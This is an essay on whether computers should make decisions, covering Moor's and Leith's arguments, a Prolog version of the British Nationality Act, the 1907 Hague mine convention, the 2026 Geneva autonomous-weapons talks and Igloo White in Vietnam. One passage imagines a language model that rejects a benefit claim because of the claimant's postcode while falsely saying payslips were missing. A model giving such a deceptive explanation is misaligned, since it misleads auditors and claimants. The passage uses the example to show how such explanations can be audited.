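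Moor argued that evidence must settle whether a computer decides well, and that the kind of evidence depends on the task. When the standards are clear, as in betting on horses, a gambler who keeps winning doesn't have to give his reasons. Grading has fuzzy standards, and since nobody can count a professor's "correct" grades, we have to examine the reasons given for individual grades. MYCIN, which recommended drugs for bacterial infections, had more than 200 if-then rules and could explain how it had reached a conclusion. In an early evaluation, experts found 75% of its recommendations acceptable, but experts disagree among themselves about treatment, so the other 25% were not necessarily errors.

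This was also Moor's reply to Weizenbaum. He argued that a doctor from outside a community may treat its members better than anyone in it, and a computer that has never had an infection may still be good at deciding about infections. Moor did not predict that a computer would one day support its rulings with detailed precedents and a superb theory of justice, but he said that Weizenbaum had not shown this to be impossible. By the same standard, "the computer says so" is no reason to accept a decision until somebody has rigorously tested the computer.

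Moor then rejected three general rules. The first would keep computers from making any decision that people want to make. Moor argued that if a computer's diagnoses saved many more lives, patients' lives would outweigh doctors' enjoyment of the work. The second would exclude computers wherever people decide better. Moor thought it could be worth losing some competence to spare people dangerous or extremely boring work. The third would forbid any decision that people cannot override. Moor imagined computers that drive cars more safely than people do, where accidents rise sharply whenever a passenger takes over, and argued that we should not let the passenger take over in that case. His conclusion contradicts Buchanan, who made willingness to override a mark of competence, but it depends on the accident figures Moor supposed.

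Moor kept one prohibition, that computers should never decide what our basic goals and values are or which of them take priority. We judge all other decisions by these goals and values, so if a computer changed them, we would have nothing left to judge it by. People also remain responsible throughout, since "one cannot sue a computer". They must keep asking how the computer's competence has been shown and why it is better to use a computer for the decision. Moor expected economic pressure to discourage them from asking.

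### A statute written as rules

In the 1980s a group at Imperial College London tried to write a law as a program. They were not answering Weizenbaum, but their work bears on his question because a judge or official applies statutes. Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986), in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, translated a large part of the 1981 Act into Prolog, a programming language based on logic. The Act's opening clause, on people born in the United Kingdom after it came into force, becomes roughly this:

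- IF the person's place of birth is the United Kingdom,
- AND the date of birth is 1 January 1983 or later,
- AND on that date at least one parent is a British citizen or is settled in the United Kingdom,
- THEN the person is a British citizen.

The program worked backwards from the conclusion and asked the user for any facts it lacked. It could also show why it was asking a question and how it had reached its answer, as Buchanan had wanted.

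The rule gets some cases wrong. Suppose an unmarried couple had a baby in London in 1984, and the father was British but the mother was neither British nor settled. The rule makes the baby a citizen, but the Act did not, because a later section counted a man as the father only of his legitimate children. Another section allowed parents to legitimise a child by marrying after the birth, so whether a man was a "parent" could depend on the date. The programmers had to revise every rule that used the word.

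Abandoned babies caused a subtler error. The Act presumes that a newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom has a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". Prolog normally treats a statement as false if it cannot prove it. With a baby whose parents are unknown, a simple translation goes wrong in three steps:

1. The program tries to prove that the baby has a qualifying parent, and fails.
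2. It concludes that the baby has no qualifying parent.
3. It treats this as showing the contrary, and refuses citizenship.

This is the opposite of what Parliament intended. The presumption exists for babies about whom nobody knows anything, but the program treats missing information as proof against them. Sergot and colleagues found the fault themselves and fixed it. In the corrected version, the presumption fails on grounds of parentage only if both parents have been identified and neither qualifies. They also noticed that the Act did not say what happens if someone later identifies the parents and neither qualifies.

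The team acknowledged that it had tested the program on only a few cases and had not tried to simulate legal reasoning as a whole. It found its mistakes by trial and error, and it also acknowledged that there is no rigorous way to prove such rules faithful to the text. Where the Act used a vague term such as "good character", the program treated the condition as met and included that assumption in its answer, as in "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character."

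Philip Leith, who had moved from computer science to the law school in Belfast, attacked the project in a 1986 article called *Fundamental Errors in Legal Logic Programming*. He restated his case in *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System* (Leith, 2010). He thought it was a mistake to suppose that law has a settled core of meaning for programmers to extract. Lawyers develop a position by arguing against another, and they reinterpret the words of a statute as they do so. A barrister whom Leith and a colleague interviewed said that in licensing law the courts had defined every word of the statute. Leith asked readers to imagine two users waving rival printouts at a judge, each claiming that they should win according to the program. Leith's colleague Bob Moles went further, and Bench-Capon (1994), who favoured logic programming himself, summarised Moles's objection as "Law is not rules".

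The programmers could fix the problem of the abandoned baby because everyone agreed on the right answer. Leith's objection about disputed words can't be fixed in the same way, because a person eventually has to tell the program whether somebody is "settled", and the opposing lawyer may contest the answer. But Leith's evidence comes largely from barristers, who see the cases that people fight over. An official who checks the citizenship of a baby born in Leeds to two British parents rarely has anything to argue about. The program was useful for such cases, and for finding gaps in a draft law, a use the team recommended. Leith also quoted a 2001 admission by Robert Kowalski, a leader of the Imperial group, that logic programming had not lived up to its promises. Kowalski was explaining why programmers had preferred languages such as Java, so his admission isn't evidence about whether a statute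 can be written as rules.

### The arguments applied to systems that learn

Speech recognition now exists and is cheap, so Weizenbaum was wrong about its cost. He was also wrong to suggest in 1972 that its main use would be spying, since people use it every day for dictation and captions. But the fall in price strengthens his worry, because cost was one of the things that protected telephone calls from eavesdropping.

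His description of programs without authors fits learned systems better than it fit the Pentagon's patchwork software, since people had written every line of that. His claim that such systems become impossible to change has held up less well. Developers can retrain a model without understanding it in detail, although they then have to check whether they changed anything else.

Current language models can also explain their decisions in ordinary English, but these explanations may not give Buchanan what he asked for. MYCIN's explanations came from the rules that had produced its advice, whereas a language model generates an explanation in the same way as any other text, so the explanation may be sensible without being the reason for the decision. Suppose a model refuses a benefit claim because of the claimant's postcode, but explains that the claimant sent no payslips. An auditor could not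 discover this by reading the explanation, and would have to run the claim again with the payslips added, and then with a different postcode.

This is a problem for Moor, who wanted to judge fuzzy decisions largely by the justifications offered and thought evidence about how a computer works internally was useful but not essential. A good written justification still helps an appeal court, which can assess the reasons on their merits whoever wrote them, but it is poor evidence that the system will treat the next claimant properly.

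Moor's prohibition also faces an objection. Johnson (2025), in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, argues that people cannot keep the choice of values away from computers, because values are intertwined with how computers make decisions. In an invented illustration, a program screens 1,000 benefits claims, 50 of them fraudulent. At a strict setting, it stops 45 fraudulent claims and 100 honest ones. At a lenient setting, it stops 30 fraudulent claims and 10 honest ones. If developers train the program to make as few mistakes as possible, it will choose the lenient setting, which makes 30 mistakes, counting both missed frauds and honest claims stopped, against 105 for the strict one. This treats one missed fraud as exactly as bad as one honest person refused, a judgment about priorities that perhaps no official ever made.

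Officials can set that exchange rate themselves, as a defender of Moor could argue they should, but only for trade-offs that somebody has noticed. A system trained on thousands of past decisions also reflects the priorities of the people who made them, including some that those people would not have defended.

Leith's objection applies only partly to learned systems. They need no definition of "good character" because they can learn how officials and courts have used the phrase, including where they disagreed. But a learned system may answer only yes or no, which hides the disputed question, whereas the 1986 program left the vague condition in its answer for an official to see and decide. A learned system may also keep applying an old meaning after the courts have adopted a new one.

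The argument about experience and respect has changed least. A model trained on a vast amount of human writing has far more information about human concerns than Weizenbaum expected a computer to have, so it is harder to maintain that its judgments must be alien. This doesn't refute his moral claim, which never depended on the computer being wrong. People who defend it today often argue from dignity that a defendant is owed a decision by someone who can understand what it is like to be sent to prison and who can be held to account for the decision. Evidence that a model sentences more consistently than judges do would not answer this argument, but it would make their position harder to defend, since they would have to tell some defendants that having a person decide their case meant a worse sentence.

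## Naval mines in 1907 and the treaty talks on autonomous weapons

In 1907, some seventy years before Weizenbaum and Moor argued about which decisions people should keep from computers, governments met at The Hague to discuss naval mines, which exploded with nobody present to make the decision. They agreed on limits, but these collapsed soon after war broke out in 1914. Dunley presents this failure as a lesson for the diplomats who have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014. In November 2026 those diplomats again put off the question of a binding treaty.

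### How a contact mine works

A moored contact mine is a sealed metal case that holds an explosive charge and enough air to float. A cable anchored to the seabed holds the case a few metres under water, out of a lookout's sight but within reach of a ship's hull. In one common design, soft lead horns stick out of the case, each holding a glass tube of acid. When a ship bends a horn, the glass breaks, the acid runs into an empty battery cell, and the current sets off the charge.

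Navies of the time also had mines that an observer on shore fired through an electric cable, so the observer could let a fishing boat pass. A contact mine needed no observer, so a ship could lay it far from any friendly coast and leave. The treaty of 1907 covers only contact mines, which it calls "automatic".

Dunley can count such mines as autonomous weapons because he defines an autonomous weapon as one that can operate without human intervention once somebody has activated it, whether or not it chooses a target. He also writes that mines were the first weapons to take humans out of the loop of military decisions, which is doubtful because traps and buried charges are much older.

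### The failed proposal for a ban

In the Russo-Japanese War, mines sank enemy warships very effectively, but they also sank neutral merchant ships. China said that drifting mines had killed five to six hundred civilians. The Chinese government had a grievance to press, and Dunley gives no independent count. But the treaty's first article deals with drifting mines, which suggests that the other delegations took the danger seriously.

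According to Dunley, the public in Britain and the United States was outraged and wanted governments to prohibit mines. Before the conference, people expected it to ban mines or limit them very strictly. Britain proposed a ban on humanitarian grounds, but a ban also suited its interests, because it had the world's strongest navy and a cheap mine could sink a battleship.

Germany opposed the ban, as the British had expected, but Dunley thinks American opposition defeated it. American politicians had condemned the Russian and Japanese minefields as strongly as anyone, but their government eventually decided that having a cheap, flexible weapon mattered more than the humanitarian objections.

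### What the convention required

The delegates signed *Hague Convention VIII relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* on 18 October 1907. In its preamble, they conceded that a ban was impossible at the time and aimed to restrict mines instead.

Under the technical rules in Article 1, a navy may lay an unanchored mine only if the mine becomes harmless within an hour after the person who laid it "ceases to control" it. In a current of two knots, a mine drifts two nautical miles in an hour, but one that stays live for a week can drift 336. An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose. If the mines of 1904–5 had worked this way, those that reached the Chinese coast would have been harmless.

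Other articles weakened these rules or left gaps around them:

- Article 2 forbids laying mines off an enemy's coast and ports "with the sole object of intercepting commercial shipping". A commander could satisfy it by pointing to any warship that might use the same port.
- Article 3 asks navies to take every possible precaution for peaceful shipping and to do their utmost to make anchored mines harmless after a limited time. If they stop watching a minefield, they must announce the danger zone, but only "as soon as military exigencies permit", and the navy that laid the mines judges when that is.
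- Article 6 deals with countries whose mines did not yet meet the standard. They promised to convert them as soon as possible, with no date.
- Article 7 applies the convention only if every country fighting in the war has joined it. In a war among ten countries, one outsider would release the other nine from the rules, even in their dealings with each other.

The duties after a war were somewhat firmer. Article 5 required each country to tell its former enemy where it had anchored mines off that enemy's coast, and to do its utmost to remove the mines in its own waters. Governments gave up little by agreeing to this, because the mines had no military use once the war was over.

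The convention came into force in January 1910 for an initial seven years. The parties agreed to reopen the question in July 1916, six months before that period ended, unless a third peace conference had already settled it. By then many of them were at war with each other, and the third conference never met.

### Mines in the First World War

Germany used mines from the first days of the war with little regard for neutral ships or civilians. Dunley finds the British record more remarkable. The prime minister, Herbert Asquith, had called mines "a hellish device". Within weeks of the war starting, his cabinet was discussing how to use them specifically against neutral vessels, and by October 1914 he had ordered the navy to lay them "on a Napoleonic scale".

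Dunley attributes the failure partly to mines being cheap and effective. He adds that arms control needs trust and accountability, but a country can plausibly deny having laid a particular mine. Each major power expected its opponents to use mines, so each developed them and planned to use them too, whatever the treaty said.

These events are good evidence that weak limits did not hold, but poorer evidence about a ban, because governments never adopted one. Defenders of a ban could argue that a clear one would have been harder to evade than a clause about a commander's "sole object". But Britain argued for a ban in 1907 and was laying mines on a vast scale seven years later, so it is hard to believe that signing one would have restrained it for long.

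Strictly speaking, the convention has not legally applied to any war since 1907, but it helped shape the customary law on sea mines, which binds countries whether or not they have signed a treaty.

### From 2007 to the talks in Geneva

In August 2007 the British roboticist Noel Sharkey warned in the *Guardian* that robot wars had become a reality. Over the next few years other specialists proposed legal limits, and in 2012 several organisations formed the campaign now called Stop Killer Robots. Its members, like many governments, object that machines cannot reliably tell civilians from combatants and that nobody would be held responsible for the deaths they cause.

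The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty to which countries add a separate protocol for each kind of weapon. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records informal meetings of experts in 2014, 2015 and 2016, after which the member states set up a formal group of governmental experts. In 2023 they told this group to work out the "elements" of a possible agreement. That year the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called on states to ban autonomous weapons by 2026. They repeated the appeal in August 2026 and, according to The Brussels Times' *UN and ICRC issue an urgent appeal on autonomous weapons* (2026), warned that the world was close to letting machines target human beings autonomously.

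The experts adopted their list of elements on 4 September 2026. *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, summarizes the main points. The list covers weapons that can kill and that can identify, select and attack targets without an operator's intervention. It excludes a weapon if the person who plans or carries out the attack decides on the specific target and the time. Under the list, states should keep these weapons under responsible human command, limit the types of target and the duration and area of an operation, and be able to stop or disable the weapon where feasible. Responsibility for their use cannot pass to a machine.

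The limit on duration resembles the one-hour rule in the 1907 Hague rules, and "where feasible" leaves room for judgment much as "military exigencies" did. The experts needn't have borrowed from the Hague rules, however, since anyone who tries to control an unattended weapon will think of limiting how long it stays active.

### The review conference of November 2026

The member states met in Geneva on 16 November to decide what the experts should do next. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted the experts to negotiate a binding protocol within a year. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, also called for a binding agreement. Support was wide, but its exact size is unclear. Stop Killer Robots published its count under the headline *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, while the legal news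 service Jurist described the same states as "supporting or open to" negotiating one. A vote in a UN General Assembly committee on 29 October is firmer evidence. In that vote, 163 countries asked the treaty's members to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China was among nine that abstained.

In a paper of 4 November, the United States argued for a non-binding text, which governments could revise as technology changed and apply without waiting for parliaments to ratify it. It also argued that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians if armed forces use them properly, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal restrictions. Russia held that existing law already covers these weapons, Jurist reports. Russia also cited its earlier paper calling for a balance between humanitarian concerns and national defence interests.

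日本時事新聞 set the proposals beside the decision:

| Proposal or decision | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria and six others | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Proposal in a conference document | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
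| The decision | A text of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

Members decide by consensus, so any one country can block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the draft changed in the final hours of the talks. On Friday afternoon the draft referred to negotiating a "framework protocol". This became a protocol, and then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts. At about two in the morning the draft still contained the word "negotiate" and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the reference to prohibitions had been removed.

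Løvold works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, and he relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors about a closed meeting. The official document does not name the countries that objected. But ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also reports that campaigners mainly blamed Russia, and the result is close to what Russia and the United States had argued for.

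The experts have until 2028 to write a text on how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons, and must agree on it by consensus. They will first meet from 1 to 5 March 2027. The conference left them to recommend whether the text should become a binding protocol, and did not decide whether existing law needs new rules or whether to prohibit any weapon outright. The ICRC wants prohibitions on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose behaviour nobody can predict.

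Participants disagreed about how much they had achieved. Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the mandate "a significant step forward" in a statement quoted in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Switzerland has a point, since the experts had previously worked only on elements and will now draft the text itself. But the experts can finish a text in 2028 without bringing a binding treaty any closer.

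### How far the comparison holds

The delegates of 1907 were responding to civilian deaths that mines had already caused. In 2026 campaigners said that drones able to strike on their own had been used in a few conflicts, but ABC News reports that armed forces had not yet deployed them widely. Supporters of a treaty therefore have less evidence of harm than China had in 1907, but more chance of acting before armies come to depend on the weapon.

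**Military advantage.** Mines were cheap and effective, and Dunley expects autonomous weapons to be the same. In 1907 Britain, the leading naval power, wanted a ban and still could not get one. In 2026 two of the leading developers of autonomous weapons resisted binding rules, and none of the seven countries that led the call for a protocol is a major military power. In this respect, the present campaign starts from a weaker position than Britain did.

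**Verification.** Hague Convention VIII does not provide for inspections. A live mine adrift was evidence that somebody's mines fell short of the convention's standard, though it did not show whose. A breach of a rule on autonomy would leave less evidence. A drone can look the same whether a pilot or the software approves each strike, and its owner may be able to switch between the two by changing a setting. Investigators would need the drone's records, which its owner holds and can alter.

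The Hague delegates regulated a particular device, the automatic contact mine. Everyone could recognise one, but the definition didn't cover later mines that react to a ship's magnetism or noise without touching it. The experts in Geneva describe what a weapon does, so their definition should survive changes in technology, but it is easier to dispute. Suppose a commander sends a drone to destroy any tank it finds in a certain valley during the next hour. The commander has chosen a type of target, a place and a period, and a government that wants to keep the drone outside the rules will say that this counts as deciding on "the specific target".

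The comparison fails when it comes to choosing targets. A mine explodes under a trawler and a cruiser alike, and everybody knows in advance that it will. Its danger to civilians depends on where it is and how long it stays live, so a time limit and a published danger zone could have prevented much of the harm. A weapon that selects its targets can also misidentify them. A time limit reduces the number of mistakes it can make, but not the chance of a mistake each time it selects a target. KSL's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* quotes the ICRC's complaint that such weapons can be "unpredictable", which is hardly true of a contact mine's response to a hull.

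The same difference gives opponents of a ban an argument that the defenders of mines did not have. A mine cannot spare anyone, but a weapon that recognises targets might hold its fire when it detects a fishing boat, and might do so more reliably than a frightened sailor. The American claim about reducing danger to civilians depends on this possibility. Whether a given weapon achieves it has to be settled by testing, not by the history of mines.

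### The case for and against a ban

Supporters of a ban can cite an earlier success under the same treaty. In 1995 its members adopted a protocol prohibiting laser weapons designed to blind people, which no army had yet used in war. By May 2026, 111 countries had joined it. Guterres and the ICRC hope to repeat this by acting early. But armies lost little by giving up blinding lasers, because they had plenty of other ways to disable a soldier. Autonomous weapons could be far more useful to them, for example as drones that keep working when the enemy jams their radio link to a pilot.

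Opponents answer that a treaty restrains only those who join it. 日本時事新聞 makes this case for Japan, whose neighbours Russia and North Korea voted against the October resolution while China abstained. If Japan joined a protocol without them, it would accept limits that they did not. The Hague delegates had dealt with the same problem through Article 7, under which no country was bound by the rules if an enemy was not, so the rules could very easily stop applying. The Geneva talks require every country to agree on the text first, which gives each one a veto.

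A group of willing countries could also write its own treaty, as Løvold recommends. Governments did this with anti-personnel landmines in 1997. More than 160 countries joined, though the United States, Russia and China stayed out. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave because they feared a Russian attack. They reasoned much as navies did before 1914, which supports Dunley's view that moral agreement is not enough. He concludes that arms control works only if the disadvantages of using the weapon outweigh the benefits, and if countries can see enough of each other's conduct to trust the agreement.

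By that standard, the ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons should be the easiest to agree on, because a commander has little use for a weapon that might attack the wrong side. The ICRC says the idea had broad support among the experts, but their final text did not include it, so military value cannot be the whole explanation. Some governments apparently did not want to accept any prohibition.

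## The sensor battlefield in Vietnam

In 1967 the United States began using a system that the Air Force called Igloo White on the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the network of jungle roads in Laos that North Vietnam used to supply its forces in the South. A contact mine detects and attacks a ship in a single step, but Igloo White separated those steps. Sensors detected movement, computers in Thailand processed the signals, and aircraft dropped the bombs. Air Force records show that officers decided where and when to bomb, although The Nation's *Automated Warfare Is Nothing New* claims that the computers did. The officers often had very little information about whom they were bombing.

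### From sensor to strike

The system grew out of a proposal by Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor who advised the Pentagon. In January 1966 he suggested a 160-mile barrier of mines, barbed wire and ditches across Vietnam and Laos. If it stopped infiltration, the United States could stop bombing the North. That summer a group of academic scientists known as the Jasons studied the idea and proposed mines and battery-powered sensors for the Laotian part. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004), the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the senior commanders in the Pacific opposed the whole scheme, but Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, went ahead in September 1966. The Marines never finished the barrier in Vietnam. The part in Laos began operating on 1 December 1967.

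Caine's *Igloo White* (1970) described the system for the Air Force while it was still running. Jets flew straight and level at 550 knots and dropped sensors in strings along a road. A camera photographed the ground at the moment of release, and analysts used the pictures to work out each sensor's position to within about 40 to 60 metres. Seismic sensors buried themselves and picked up vibrations. Acoustic sensors, which hung in the trees by parachute or stuck in the ground, picked up engines and voices.

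Each sensor sent out its own radio code. The signal was too weak to reach Thailand, so an aircraft circling above the trail relayed it to the Infiltration Surveillance Center at Nakhon Phanom air base. A computer there charted each sensor's activations minute by minute for the previous 40 minutes. A truck appeared as a run of activations that moved from one sensor to the next.

To see how this led to a target, suppose three sensors lie 300 metres apart along a road, and something sets off the first at 22:10, the second at 22:12 and the third at 22:14. It is moving at 150 metres a minute, or 9 kilometres an hour. If it stays on the road at that speed, it will reach a bend 3 kilometres past the last sensor at 22:34, and an officer can send a jet to bomb the bend then.

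From November 1969 a team at Nakhon Phanom did this every night in an operation called Commando Bolt. Their screens showed a "worm" moving along a map of the road at the truck's estimated speed, and the times the truck was expected to reach several points chosen in advance. The jets generally dropped cluster bombs that covered an area about 3,000 feet long and 2,200 feet wide (about 61 hectares). Brigadier General William Evans, the Air Force's special assistant for sensors, told reporters in 1971 that his service bombed a zone rather than a point because it never saw the trucks.

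### Where people decided

People made several decisions before any bomb fell:

1. A committee met daily to choose where to put sensors. In Laos, the American ambassador had to approve each string.
2. An interpreter judged whether a run of activations was a truck. Wind, thunder, rain and animals, especially frogs, also set off the seismic sensors. If the string included a microphone, the interpreter could ask a colleague to listen.
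3. In Commando Bolt, the interpreter and an experienced fighter pilot sat at neighbouring screens, discussed whether the target was real, and called the strike.
4. For other strikes, the center reported the target to the officers who controlled aircraft over Laos. They normally sent an air controller to look at it and direct the bombers.
5. The aircrew released the weapons.

Igloo White therefore kept a human in the loop for every bombing raid, and The Nation is wrong about the procedure. The computers still shaped the decision, because the interpreter knew a target only as a row of numbers. He could reject a pattern that didn't look like a truck, but he couldn't tell who was in a truck.

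The Air Force also relaxed the requirement that someone look at a target before it was bombed. In Commando Bolt, aircrews could bomb through cloud without seeing the target. *Sensors, Sensor-Related Devices and Special Uses*, a later Air Force account, describes a further step in July 1971. Until then, when microphones picked up activity in a suspected truck park, the Air Force had sent aircraft to look at or photograph the area before choosing where to strike. After that, staff could call a strike based on the sounds alone. They had called two such strikes by the time of the account, with unknown results.

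The system's mines did attack without a human decision. Aircraft scattered these small mines around some of the sensors to stop North Vietnamese soldiers from removing them. Like the naval mines of 1907, they exploded no matter who set them off. Mines were also the oldest technology in the electronic battlefield. Caine wrote that they had proved relatively ineffective by July 1968, after which the Air Force valued the system mainly for its information.

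### Westmoreland's forecast and Proxmire's objection

General William Westmoreland, who had commanded American forces in Vietnam and was now the Army's chief of staff, expected automation to go much further. In a speech to the Association of the United States Army on 14 October 1969, reprinted in the Congressional Record (1970), he predicted that on future battlefields enemy forces would be "located, tracked, and targeted almost instantaneously" through data links, computer-assisted evaluation of intelligence and automated fire control. The first round would almost certainly kill, and the Army would have less need for large forces to pin an enemy in place. He thought this was at most ten years away, given cooperation from industry and science.

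Westmoreland said the system would help commanders make sound and timely decisions. He did not propose to remove them, and he expected to still need skilled soldiers. But he also looked forward to battlefields where "we can destroy anything we locate". He did not address the problem that a sensor can locate people without establishing who they are.

Senator William Proxmire of Wisconsin questioned the electronic battlefield program in a speech on 6 July 1970, mostly over its cost. He said the Pentagon had already spent nearly $2 billion on it, that the bill might reach $20 billion, and that Congress had never specifically authorised it. He also warned that "the sensors cannot tell the difference between soldiers and women and children," and that explosives scattered from the air could wipe out whole villages and, like old land mines, endanger civilians for years. He said he was not necessarily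 against the program but wanted Congress to study it before paying for more.

A week later Proxmire complained that the system might be unable to tell combatants from civilians. The law of war requires armed forces to make this distinction and attack only combatants, a duty known as distinction. His objection was correct for seismic sensors, which register a footstep but nothing about the person who took it. It was weaker for trucks driving at night down a military supply road, where few of the people aboard were likely to be children. The scattered mines were the clearest case of what he feared, because they exploded without any human review.

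The debate soon turned to secrecy. Senator Barry Goldwater of Arizona, an enthusiast for the system, said it was so highly classified that even the Armed Services Committee had been unable to hold hearings on it, and implied that Proxmire had revealed secrets. Proxmire answered that he had used only public sources. The main one was Westmoreland's speech, which Goldwater himself had put into the Congressional Record nine months earlier. Senator Stuart Symington, a senior member of the Armed Services Committee, said he had first learned of the electronic barrier from a weekly magazine.

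### The closed hearings and the surrender flag

The committee appointed three senators, Howard Cannon, Goldwater and Daniel Inouye, to investigate the program. They heard witnesses in closed session on 18, 19 and 24 November 1970. The Senate Armed Services Committee published the testimony as *Investigation into electronic battlefield program* (1971).

The student newspaper Oregon Daily Emerald (1972) quoted from the hearings in a long, sarcastic article. Officers laid sensors on the table for the senators to see, and one kept beeping because of all the disturbance in the room. Goldwater thought the system might be one of the greatest advances in warfare since gunpowder. Witnesses said that sensors around American camps had given early warning of attacks and saved lives. When an investigator asked about false alarms, Major Jerry Hudson replied that the interpreters had had trouble with them,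 but that the term had since been dropped and a false alarm was now called "a non-targetable activation".

Major General John Deane responded to Proxmire's objection by conceding that a sensor would not normally identify anyone. The only exception he could think of was a microphone that let a listener tell from a conversation that the speakers were enemy. Otherwise, a commander had to rely on his best judgement and on knowing where his own side's forces were. Deane believed that, with the commanders he had known, "if they had doubts, they would not fire".

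Deane's answer reasonably puts the duty of distinction on a person who can carry it out, but knowing where friendly troops are doesn't tell a commander where the civilians are. He also needs some reason to doubt that a target is military, and a chart of sensor activations gives him few. A family driving a truck down the trail would have produced much the same pattern as a truck carrying ammunition. Deane was also vouching for the character of officers he knew, and he cited no rule that required them to hold fire.

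The newspaper's article, printed in January 1972, described a future battlefield with nobody in Deane's position. It described three possible accidents: a programming error that destroys a neutral village, a faulty sensor that triggers a strike on American technicians, and an automatic weapon that can detect everything except a surrender flag, because "someone forgot to tell it about" surrender. In these accidents, nobody would be able to say who had died or why the computer had ordered the bombing. The article mocked an organisation in which only machines can be held responsible for what they do.

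It made the same complaint about how the Pentagon bought the system. The parts were spread across all the services and several dozen companies, with no prime contractor, no published timetable and no single budget entry. If a component failed, Congress had no central office to blame. The complaint was partly unfair, since the Pentagon did have a planning group in charge of the sensors, but the group had a deliberately dull name and few members of Congress knew what it did.

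Some protesters, including Brown, Brown and colleagues (1972) in *Science Against the People*, blamed the Jasons, who had designed the barrier in 1966. In the spring of 1972, about a hundred students occupied the physics building at Columbia University to persuade five physicists to leave the group. It is fair to ask the Jasons to answer for the idea, but they did not choose the targets, and other people made decisions for several years between their summer study and any particular strike.

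### The audit of 1971

In August 1970 Proxmire asked Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), to investigate. GAO's *Cost and Effectiveness of Electronic Sensor and Surveillance Systems*, completed in 1971, put the cost of the sensor program and its special munitions at $1.4 billion for fiscal years 1967 to 1970. Congress had voted another $219.7 million for 1971. These figures leave out the pay of military personnel and the Army's other battlefield computers, which helps explain why Proxmire was by then citing a total of $3.25 billion.

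In its audit, GAO doubted that police would have much use for the sensors, partly because of their size and cost. It also noted that the military used them mainly in areas where it took any movement of people or vehicles as evidence of unfriendly activity.

This partly answers Proxmire. Sensors don't need to tell soldiers from children if there are no children in the area. But then someone has to make that distinction on a map before the first sensor lands. If that person is wrong, or if villagers later return to their fields, the sensors will not correct the mistake, and the interpreter will keep treating every footstep as hostile.

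GAO concluded that an objective evaluation of whether the system worked was not feasible. Confirming the result of a strike required inspecting the damage almost at once, which was frequently impossible because the weather was bad, no troops were available, or the area was too dangerous. The auditors thought sensors had probably saved some American lives and destroyed some enemy supplies, but they could not say how many or how much. They treated the purchase of newer sensors as a policy question for the government and Congress. Their list of unknowns covers American lives, enemy losses and troops spared for other work, but not civilian deaths.

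The Air Force's own records support the auditors' findings. Caine cites a study in which the interpreters' truck counts closely matched those of air controllers who saw the convoys, so the system was good at detecting traffic where it had sensors. But sensors covered only 3.5 per cent of the roads in Laos that trucks could use, and in 1972 North Vietnamese tanks came all the way down the trail undetected. The North Vietnamese also drove animals past the sensors and hung buckets of urine in the trees to fool the sensors that detected people by smell.

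It is much less certain what the bombs hit. By mid-January 1970 nobody had been able to observe the results of 64 per cent of the fast-jet strikes in Commando Bolt. The Air Force nonetheless reported destroying or damaging 20,000 trucks on the trail in the 1970–71 dry season. Senate staff replied that this was far more trucks than the American embassy believed North Vietnam had, and the intelligence agencies discounted pilots' claims by 75 per cent. In a more recent analysis cited by Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Air Force historian Eduard Mark found that the claims roughly match the number of trucks North Vietnam imported, though he said this does not prove the claims.

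### Sparrow's argument and Arkin's reply

The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow raised the problem of surrender again 35 years later, in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an aircraft, controlled by artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. He asked whom we could justly hold responsible for this war crime, and considered three candidates.

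- **The programmers.** If they warned the buyer that the system might make bad choices, it seems unfair to blame them for one. Sparrow added that a machine which learns from experience will do things its makers could not predict, and compared them to parents whose child has grown up.
- **The commanding officer.** The officer ordered the mission, but the more freely a machine chooses its own targets, the less those orders determine what it does.
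- **The machine.** To hold it responsible we would have to be able to punish it, and Sparrow could not see how a machine could suffer in the way that punishment requires.

Sparrow concluded that when an autonomous weapon does harm, there may be nobody who can fairly be held to account. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Sparrow held that fighting a just war requires someone to be answerable for each death, so it would be wrong to use such weapons at all.

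The 1972 newspaper article also describes a weapon killing a surrendering soldier and raises much the same worry as Sparrow, but its argument is different. In the article, the weapon kills the soldier because somebody forgot to include a rule, so we can blame that person or whoever failed to test the weapon. Sparrow's aircraft recognises the surrender and attacks anyway, for reasons of its own. Surrender is also an obvious example, since the law of war forbids attacks on soldiers who have given up, so the resemblance is no evidence that Sparrow had seen the article.

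The Nation rejects the idea of a responsibility gap. People design these weapons and deploy them knowing they will make mistakes, so people remain responsible for the results. I think this easily applies to a commander who knows a weapon's error rate.

If a commander sends out a weapon that picks the wrong target one time in ten, he has accepted those deaths in advance and can be held responsible for them. Sparrow's argument is harder to answer when nobody had reason to expect that kind of mistake. Even then, a government could require the commander to accept responsibility before he uses the weapon, although Sparrow would reply that agreeing to take the blame does not mean he deserves it.

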